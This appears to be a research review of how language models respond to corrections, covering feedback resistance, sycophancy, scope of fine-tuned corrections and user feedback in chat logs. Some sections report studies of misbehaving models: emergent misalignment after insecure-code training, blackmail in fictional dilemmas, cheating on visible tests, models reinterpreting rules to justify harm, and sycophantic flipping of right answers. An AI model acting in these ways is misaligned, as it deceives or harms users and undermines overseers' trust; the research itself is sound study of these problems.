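| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

Maverick's gain on AIME was from 14 questions solved to 22. Detailed comments on a problem help models a lot with that same problem.

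The GPQA scores also show how poorly the models used the bare verdicts. Each question has four options, so a model that crossed off every rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. Maverick had more than four attempts and still scored only about 86%. Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

### How far the models fell short

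Every solver stopped improving before it reached what Jiang and colleagues call its target accuracy, the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

For each problem that remained unsolved, another model, o4-mini, read the full record of attempts and comments and decided whether the solver had failed to use good feedback, the feedback was poor, or something else had gone wrong. The target is, in effect, the share of problems the solver solved plus the share it missed despite good feedback. If the solver solves 85 of 100 problems and 10 of its 15 failures came after good feedback, the target is 95%.

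For the problems that the two Claude 3.7 solvers never solved, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to the solver, depending on the test (100% on AIME). Two people checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 96% of them.

Even so, the paper calls these failures "resistance", which seems too strong for some of them. A student who is told to "use the perpendicular bisectors" but cannot do the geometry has not ignored the teacher. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the model's ability, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model ignored a hint or couldn't carry it out. The target is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a score these models could have reached. The repeated multiple-choice answers are stronger evidence of resistance, because crossing off an option takes no skill.

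Jiang and colleagues looked for causes and ruled out several:

- **Familiar topics.** Models were no more stubborn about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get many views.
- **Long calculations.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- **Unusually hard questions.** At least one of the three Llama models failed on 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of them.
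- **The layout of the prompt.** Presenting the same history as a dialogue made little difference.

Confidence is a more likely cause, although the evidence depends on how it is measured. The average probability of the words in a model's first answer did not predict how much it would improve. Semantic entropy did. To calculate this, researchers sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. Models improved less on questions where their answers nearly all agreed. This is slightly circular, since a model that gives the same answer almost every time is likely to give it again on the next attempt. (The paper's section on limitations still lists confidence among the causes it rules out.)

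Jiang and colleagues forced the solver to try something new by having it write 25 answers, discarding any that had already failed, and picking one of the rest at random. Scores rose but stayed below the target.

### Newer tests

The solvers date from early 2025 or shortly before, so current models may not fall short by the same amount. More recent tests suggest that models now use most corrections but still fail in similar ways.

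*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a test in which responses contain planted errors, such as a swapped name, and a simulated user comments on them. When the user pointed to the problem without giving the answer ("I think the location is wrong"), Gemini 3 Flash dealt with it 90.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% when the user said only "Nope" and 81.7% when there was no comment. Compared with no comment, pointing to the problem cut failures by about half, and "Nope" cut them by less than a fifth. In one of the four groups of test items, "Nope" did worse than no comment.

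*Seq@K* (2026) follows models through several rounds of feedback. In one case, a model that was supposed to decline an off-topic question failed to do so in all five attempts. On two programming tests, DeepSeek and Qwen models were especially likely to resubmit exactly the code that had just failed. Revisions also altered parts nobody had questioned, and even a revision that satisfied every request often failed overall because it broke something that had been right. Jiang and colleagues could not have seen this problem, since each of their questions had a single answer and the exercise ended once the model gave it.

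Programs can also supply the feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models retried 32 programming problems after receiving error messages and details of failed tests. All four improved, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, improved more steadily than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the problems that models had failed most often, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. Tayal and colleagues also point out that a model can receive an accurate error message and still misidentify the cause of the error.

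### Wrong and right answers without an explanation

If detailed comments help so much, explanations should also help when a model learns from examples in its context. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, found that they didn't. They put eight worked mathematics problems in a model's context and then gave it a new task. The eight examples came in three forms:

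- the problem and a right answer
- the problem, a wrong answer and a right answer
- the problem, a wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake and a right answer

The tasks were to solve a new problem, fix a wrong answer, or judge whether an answer or a single step was correct. In 88% of comparisons across seven models and four sets of problems, the models did better when given only the wrong and right answers than when also given explanations. The advantage was usually small, averaging 1.9 percentage points for solving new problems and 2.2 for fixing wrong answers.

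The wrong answers seem to have helped. Because they make the context longer, Alazraki and colleagues also tested a context of about the same length with fourteen right answers and no wrong ones. The eight pairs of wrong and right answers did better in over 80% of comparisons. This gives some support to Saxton's idea that learners benefit from seeing the wrong and right forms together.

But in this design, the explanations contained little that a model couldn't get from the pairs of wrong and right answers. In one example, a box holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, with 20 calories in each cookie. The wrong answer finds the calories in a bag and divides by 4, and the right answer multiplies 80 cookies by 20. A capable model can work out the explanation, which is to multiply instead of dividing, by comparing the two answers. People rated the models' own explanations of errors from 0 to 2, and the average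 was 0.98 for models that had seen only the pairs, 1.01 for models that had also seen explanations, and 0.68 for models that had seen only right answers.

The explanations were also about different problems from the ones being asked. Knowing why someone miscounted calories is little help with a question about fish in an aquarium. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* describes a method meant to address this by having a model make mistakes on a few examples, draw general principles from those mistakes, and apply them to new questions.

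Alazraki and colleagues' result shows that explanations add little once a model can see both the wrong and the right answer. It doesn't show that contrast teaches more than explanation, because they never tested an explanation without the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' solvers couldn't see the right answer, and the comments they received were about the problem they were solving. Explanations seem most useful in that situation.

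### Accepting a correction that is wrong

A model can also be too willing to change its answer. Suppose the airline agent rightly refuses to change a basic economy flight, and the customer replies, "That's wrong, your colleague changed one for me last week." If the agent gives in, it has accepted a false correction. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and other kinds of excessive agreement.

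In an earlier experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers across seven classification tasks. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports large differences between three small open models from 2024. Pushback with no argument or alternative answer changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions, 10.7% of Mistral 7B's and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's. Stating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more answers than stating it once.

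A flip rate alone can be misleading, because changing an answer is sometimes correct. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each changes 20 answers after pushback, a flip rate of 20%. One fixes 18 wrong answers and abandons 2 right ones, so it ends with 86 correct. The other fixes 2 and abandons 18, so it ends with 54.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 short replays, comparing each with the same replay without the user's pushback. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. The wording of the pushback also mattered, since the models that changed most when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones that changed most when a user only expressed doubt. Models were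 several times more likely to change answers they were unsure of, but in the most affected cases about half of the changes were on questions where the model had been certain.

There is no good single figure for how often today's models abandon right answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separate measures of how often a model gives up a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it fixes a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence.

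### Why training on criticism can make this worse

Training a model to follow criticism can encourage it to give in if the criticism in training is always right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a teacher with the answer key criticises only the 20 mistakes. Changing its answer after every criticism never replaces a right answer, so training doesn't discourage the habit. If a user then asks "are you sure?" after all 100 answers, a model with this habit will abandon 80 right answers and fix at most 20 wrong ones.

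Jiang and colleagues' test also would not penalize a model that always gave in, because solvers received comments only on wrong answers and their scores could never fall. Teaching a model in dialogue with a teacher that knows the answer, as Cook and colleagues did, improves its use of feedback, but it could also reward the model for always giving in unless some of the criticism is mistaken.

Ordinary training also contributes to changed answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research that traced them to training that rewards agreeable responses over correct ones. It also cites evidence that when a model accepts a wrong correction, it can still represent the right answer internally while a later layer overrides it, in which case the user has not really persuaded the model.

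It seems best to train models on a mix of valid and invalid criticism and give them some way to check which is which. A model acting as an airline agent, for example, can check a customer's claim against the fare rules in its policy. If training included only false criticism and rewarded the model for keeping its answer, the model could learn to ignore all criticism. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns that reducing sycophancy can also make models worse at accepting good evidence.

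### How these failures differ from a pupil's

Language learners often miss a correction or don't realise that it is about their grammar. A model has every word of the correction in its context, so if it doesn't act on the correction, the failure must come after it receives the words.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. It assumed that the region near the center was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The feedback explained that slanted lines bound the region. When asked whether its understanding had changed, the model said yes and described the slanted lines correctly. It then used a square region and answered 1/4 again. Across the experiment, models said that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their view over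 95% of the time, including when they went on to repeat the mistake.

The closest human parallel is probably a learner who knows a rule but can't yet use it. The New Zealand learners did much better on the past tense in an untimed written test than in speech. Practice may help them, but a model gains nothing lasting from practice within a conversation.

Stressing the corrected word helps a pupil who might otherwise miss it, but repeating it probably won't help a model that has already restated the correction accurately. Pointing to the faulty step or ruling out answers that have already failed is more promising. Checking the new answer is also safer than relying on the model's statement that it has understood.

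## Tests of how far a correction spreads in a model

A model can understand a correction and act on it, but still apply it in the wrong places. Stephan and colleagues built scope tests to check for this. When the correction is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, new in-scope questions test whether the model also applies it to them. Near-scope questions (similar but not covered) and out-of-scope questions (unrelated) test whether the model applies it where it shouldn't.

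Questions just outside a correction's scope are a harder test of whether it spreads too far than unrelated ones. A model that drops its explanations whenever it reads the word "Python" will still explain relativity normally, but it will wrongly omit the explanation when asked "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"

### From one sentence to three datasets

Stephan and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure this systematically, in 2024. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half of them their own and half written by GPT-4, and each was meant to apply only in some situations. The learner was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their method, C3PO, needs nothing from the user beyond the one sentence:

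1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope questions, and near-scope questions that look similar but should not trigger the feedback. Out-of-scope questions come from an existing general collection.
3. The learner answers all the questions as it normally would.
4. For the in-scope questions only, the learner revises its answer to follow the feedback.

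This produces three datasets. The in-scope dataset pairs each question *x* with a revised answer *y⁺* and the original answer *y⁻*. The other two pair questions with the original answers, which the learner should keep giving.

The training objective has one term for each dataset:

Loss = DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × SFT(near-scope)

SFT is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, −log *P*(*y* | *x*), applied here to the model's own earlier answers, so it rises if the model drifts away from them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly to resist that drift. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, its loss is:

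−log σ( log [*P*(*y⁺* | *x*) / *P₀*(*y⁺* | *x*)] − log [*P*(*y⁻* | *x*) / *P₀*(*y⁻* | *x*)] )

*P₀* is the model before training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the output of σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the output of σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

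Stephan and colleagues show that, at one setting, a model that perfectly optimized the DPO term would immediately give the answer it would otherwise have given after revising. Self-distillation has a similar aim, but C3PO changes only the cases that the feedback covers.

### Less spread, at some cost in adherence

Stephan and colleagues scored each method by comparing its answers with the untrained model's answers to the same questions. GPT-4 or a simple rule rated how much better each new answer followed the feedback, from −1 to 1. Adherence is the average score on in-scope questions. Spread is the average absolute value of the score on near-scope and out-of-scope questions. The combined score is the average of adherence and one minus spread.

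| Method | Adherence | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the context | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the context, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on revised and unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

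Putting the feedback in the context gave the best adherence but a lot of spread, even though the model was instructed to apply it only where relevant. C3PO lowered spread from 0.50 to 0.15 and adherence by about a sixth. The paper's abstract describes this as a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but the table shows a drop of 35 points, or 70%.

An uncorrected model would have an adherence of 0 and a spread of 0, for a combined score of 0.50. Feedback in the context scored only slightly higher than that, and DPO on in-scope pairs scored lower.

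C3PO adds only two terms to that version of DPO, and they improved adherence as well as restraint. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a result that may explain why. DPO training on a much larger model mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the preferred ones more likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two likelihoods. C3PO's extra terms may prevent this by keeping the model close to normal answers.

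These results probably make restraint look easier than it is in practice. The test questions came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training questions, so the near-scope tests resembled the training cases. GPT-4's inference about what the user meant could also be wrong, since a user who asks for "code only" might want it for some questions about C++ too. However, the spread score counts any random difference between two answers as a change, which makes every method look worse. Mistral-7B was a small model even in 2024, so current models may be better at applying feedback in their context only where it is relevant.

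### When every example calls for the new behavior

Later work found the same problem in much stronger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question left out necessary details. They trained it on examples of doing so, and it began asking for it all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

Each example was reasonable by itself, but if every training question needs clarification, "always ask" fits the data as well as "ask only when something is missing". Gold's learner has the same problem because it never sees a counterexample to a guess that is too broad. The near-scope examples in C3PO provide those counterexamples.

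The team found that mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent unwanted changes. They also had a model read batches of the new examples, list recurring patterns, and count how common each one was. Removing a pattern from the data only partly removed it from the trained model. When they filtered out examples that opened by validating the user's emotions, the share of the model's answers that opened that way fell from 26% to 20%.

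C3PO trains a model on one sentence of feedback. Researchers now often train a model on a set of written principles instead, and they test whether the reasons behind those principles affect what the model learns.

### Two ways a reason can help

"Explanations improve generalization" can mean two things. Suppose the airline agent learns to refuse flight changes on basic economy tickets. We then test it on 100 new requests for flight changes, which it should refuse, and 100 requests for cabin changes, which it should allow.

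| Training | Flight changes refused | Cabin changes allowed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | 60 | 70 | 65% |
| Correction with reason A | 90 | 70 | 80% |
| Correction with reason B | 60 | 100 | 80% |

In these invented results, both reasons raise the overall score by the same amount, reason A by widening correct transfer and reason B by reducing wrong transfer. A test with only flight changes would miss the benefit of reason B, just as a test of the dative rule with only verbs like *give* would miss learners who still say "explain him the problem".

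A reason usually seems to narrow what a model learns when it appears in the request of a training example, and to widen it when it appears in the answer.

### Reasons in the request

The best-known evidence for narrowing comes from a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This result is known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the study.

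In a control condition, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not show the broad misbehavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that providing insecure code in response to such a request did not imply malicious intent, so training was less likely to teach the model a malicious character.

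Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control and added what was in effect a near-scope test. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites a study in which open models trained on the control data were significantly more misaligned than untrained ones. So the harmless reason prevented most of the spread, but in at least one model some misalignment remained in contexts that resembled the training data.

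Inoculation prompting turns this into a training method. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, trains on the usual answers, and removes the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English. It still often used capitals, though less than it would have without the instruction.

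Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so the model has less to learn. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time normally and 95% of the time with the instruction. Counting only the choice of language, its loss on a Spanish answer is −log 0.01, or 4.6, without the instruction and about 0.05 with it. Training with the instruction therefore creates very little pressure to change how the model answers without it.

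This can't fully explain the effects of written feedback. A critique in the input also makes the revised answer less surprising, but the models that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained with critiques still improved at mathematics when given none. The difference may be that a model needs no new skill to choose Spanish, but still has to work out the solution when it has a critique.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on the insecure-code data with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less of the broad misbehavior. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention an error did not work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

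A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), measured both the wanted skill and the unwanted behavior. In one of its four settings, every training solution cheated by working only for the test case that the model could see. A model trained with an instruction asking for this kind of cheating wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, the trained model even wrote more correct programs than the original model.

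Instructions that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training usually prevented it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth case, the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and none of the instructions brought out any cheating. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. In a test of excessive agreement with users, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

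Inoculation has the same weakness as the harmless reason. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could look normal without a special prompt but misbehave when the prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. A model trained with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes adopted the unwanted character when told never to adopt unexpected ones. A trainer who relies on a reason to limit a correction should therefore test the model with both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the reason.

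### Reasons in the answer

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether including reasons in training answers would help stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a similar opportunity to act harmfully and did not take it. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for acting well, and the rate fell to about 3%.

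Training on a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, had a similar benefit. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, so the benefit extended beyond the dilemmas.

The most important step in making the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the principles in its constitution, a document describing how it should behave. The harmful rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. But the rewriting may have improved more than the reasons in the answers, so the result is evidence for the value of better answers in general. The fictional dilemmas also test only whether the correction spreads to new cases where it should apply, because a model that lectured users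 about ethics during ordinary requests would score just as well on them.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects.

| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
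| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |

The stated rule produced much wider transfer, probably because the model learned to write the rule and then act consistently with it. The habit spread just as widely when training ignored the boxed answers. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set produced more than half of the gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%, so an experiment that adds reasons should compare them with several kinds of filler.

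The boxing result also shows why researchers need to decide on a correction's scope before they test it. De la Fuente and Conmy wanted the model to box every answer, so they counted 94.5% as success. If they had wanted boxes only in mathematics, the same number would have indicated severe overgeneralization.

Their test of concern for animal welfare measures both effects. They trained models on advice about food, pets and pest control that gave animal suffering as a reason, and trained a comparison model on much the same advice with practical reasons instead. On 200 new prompts, the models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals. They still answered coding and science questions normally, without mentioning animals. This is good evidence of wider transfer without much wrong transfer. However, the judge scored expressions of concern, which the training answers already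 contained, and it is fairly easy to avoid mentioning animals when answering a coding question.

### Reasons that change the direction of spread

A reason can also determine which new cases a model treats as similar. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for preferring certain cheeses. The first copy's documents said the cheeses were affordable, and the second's connected the preference with American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences. The first went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second favored pro-American political positions. Examples of a preference don't determine how widely it should apply, and here the reasons in the documents provided that information.

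The same researchers compared three versions of a set of safety rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with detailed subrules. The last two were about equally long. Both additions reduced harmful behavior in new situations. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its rules to justify a harmful action, which is a kind of wrong transfer. For one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For a newer model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons therefore seem to help models avoid misusing a rule, as well as apply it more widely.

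The animal-welfare test and this comparison measure both wider correct transfer and less wrong transfer. So do the inoculation experiments, which checked that models kept the wanted skill while losing the unwanted behavior. Stephan and colleagues used near-scope questions more systematically than any of these studies but did not compare feedback with and without reasons. An experiment that made that comparison using systematic near-scope questions would show much more clearly what a reason adds to a correction.

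### When reasons made little difference

Other experiments found weaker benefits from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the same five rules with no reason, with the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, or with a reason based on a value. The three versions differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability, and they gave harmful answers at similar rates after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. However, the value-based reasons were rather strained, and more convincing ones might have worked better. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

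OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems choosing good or bad actions, including their reasons. The documents changed its answers to similar questions. But in conversations and tasks less like the documents, models trained on good examples usually behaved about the same as models trained on bad ones. The experiment didn't compare documents with and without reasons, so it is better evidence about training on documents than about the effect of explanations.

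*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well descriptions of rules hold up against examples. Models that chose ships for trading runs were trained on documents describing a charter of rules that should take priority over profit. When the later fine-tuning examples fitted both the charter and profit, one model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

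Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two. The documents raised correct use of those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. To make a correction reach new cases, a trainer should probably give the reason and varied examples, and check the examples carefully, since a few that contradict the reason can outweigh it.

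## Corrections that users give to deployed chatbots

Someone who corrects a chatbot is usually trying to get a usable answer, not to teach it anything. Suppose the airline agent books a flight for the wrong day. The customer might:

- rephrase the request: "I need to fly on the Friday."
- complain: "That's wrong."
- point to the error: "Check the date."
- supply the answer: "It should be the 14th."
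- give a reason: "You counted from today, but the conference starts next week."

Researchers have searched large public logs for messages like these, and they disagree about whether models can learn much from them.

### How often users correct a chatbot

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' reactions into five types. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback.

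| What the user did | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asked for something missing, or for confirmation | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Said what was wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The third row combines pointers to the error, supplied answers and reasons, so the study's counts can't be used to tell how often users explain anything. Together, these make up only 18 of the 92 critical messages. Most commonly, users rephrase their request without openly saying there was an error, as in a recast. The types also overlap, as the examples in the first and third rows suggest. A second person relabelled part of the sample and agreed on the type for 79% of the instances that both had found.

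Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same types to every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people mostly compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, and praise was rare in both samples.

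These rates are probably too high to describe chatbot use in general. The LMSYS data include only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the user may have thought of the labels only after seeing the plot.

Automatic searches for feedback add more noise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to extract 173,859 instances of feedback from the LMSYS logs, but only 43% of its extracts from the hand-labelled conversations matched a human label.

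For users of coding agents, *SWE-chat* (2026) separates corrections, in which the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, from failure reports and from rejections, in which the user refuses or undoes the work. A failure report can contain evidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one user reran a build, tried it with a new checkpoint, and reported that it was "broken still". That gives the agent more information than "ur wrong", a user's message to ChatGPT quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026).

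### Whether a user's comment improves the answer

From each dataset, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges in which an automatic detector had found negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini then answered each original request twice, once from the request alone and once by revising the old answer based on the user's comment. A reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, compared the two. The table shows how often the revised answer scored higher.

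| What the reward model saw | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the comment | 48% | 44% |
| Only the request | 19% | 9% |

The second row is not very surprising. If someone asks for flights to Rome and then says "direct ones only", a judge that sees only the first message has no reason to prefer direct flights. The first row is harder to explain, because a revision that follows the comment should do well when the judge can also see the comment.

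The revisions may have been at a disadvantage because they had to start from the old answer, which in 54% of the LMSYS conversations came from Vicuna-13B, a weak model from 2023. Many of the comments probably weren't corrections. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, only 30% of the messages the detector marked as negative feedback actually were.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind. The table compares answers written from scratch with revised answers to the same requests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and the WildBench sample has 500 longer and more detailed ones.

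| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: scratch | MT-Bench: revised | WildBench: scratch | WildBench: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Revised answers did better on MT-Bench in three of four cases and worse on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear, detailed instructions less closely. Such a model would be overgeneralizing, by assuming that everyone who makes a request wants what one user later asked for.

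*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by the same three researchers as the 2024 study, argues that the scoring is the problem. In its experiments, a model revises the old answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checks whether each revision fixed the problem the comment was about.

Some of the problems were the planted errors described earlier, this time with comments saying how to fix them. Others came from 1,000 real comments. A model filtered out about half of those because they reflected one person's taste or circumstances.

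| Errors and revising model | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Gain in points | Remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9 | 68% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 32 | 62% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the second row, which is why it also describes the gains as 9% to 35%.)

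The smaller model gains more points mainly because it fixes fewer problems unaided. The last column shows that comments removed a slightly smaller share of its failures than of the larger model's on planted errors, and a much smaller share on real ones. On planted errors, pointing to the problem without giving the fix still added 17 points for the smaller model, and saying only that the answer was wrong added 10.

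The same judge's results were different when it had to choose the better of two revisions. For Gemini 3 Flash on planted errors, it preferred the revision made without the comment 38% of the time and the one made with it 27% of the time; the rest were ties. Even on the 205 planted errors that only the revision with the comment fixed, it chose that revision just 55% of the time. Revisions made without comments contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to reward. It also seemed to have trouble detecting errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix alone.

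The results on planted errors are strong evidence that ordinary preference scores can hide the benefit of a comment, but the evidence from real comments is weaker. Human checkers agreed well with the judge about whether a planted error was gone (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but for real comments kappa was only 0.24. The judge also counted a real problem as fixed if the revision did what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken.

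The rebuttal doesn't fully address Liu and colleagues' result, because it includes no answers written from scratch and trains no models. Both results could be right, since a comment can help a model repair an old answer, but a strong model may do even better by ignoring a weak old answer and starting again.

### Training on the user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on users' replies without sorting them first. They used self-distillation, with the user's next message in place of a written critique. For example, if a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the method makes the extra words in the previous answer less likely.

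Four small models were trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Their scores rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the answers, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow instructions. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, gained the most on AlpacaEval, but its score on difficult mathematics and programming questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

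Buening and colleagues report that irrelevant or nonsensical replies hardly change the model's token probabilities, so the method produces almost no update from them. But a relevant reply may express a wish that other users don't share.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate these cases. Their method, SLIFT, has the model split each reply into single points and compare each point with the original request:

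- **Fix:** something that every fully valid answer needs, such as a corrected fact. The model learns it as default behavior.
- **Spec:** an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking. The model learns to apply it only where it seems relevant.
- **Null:** an unrelated request, a contradiction, or a complaint that asks for no particular change. The model doesn't train on it.

One model labelled 19% of the points in real user feedback as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Most of what users say doesn't become default behavior, and a bare "that's wrong" has no effect on training.

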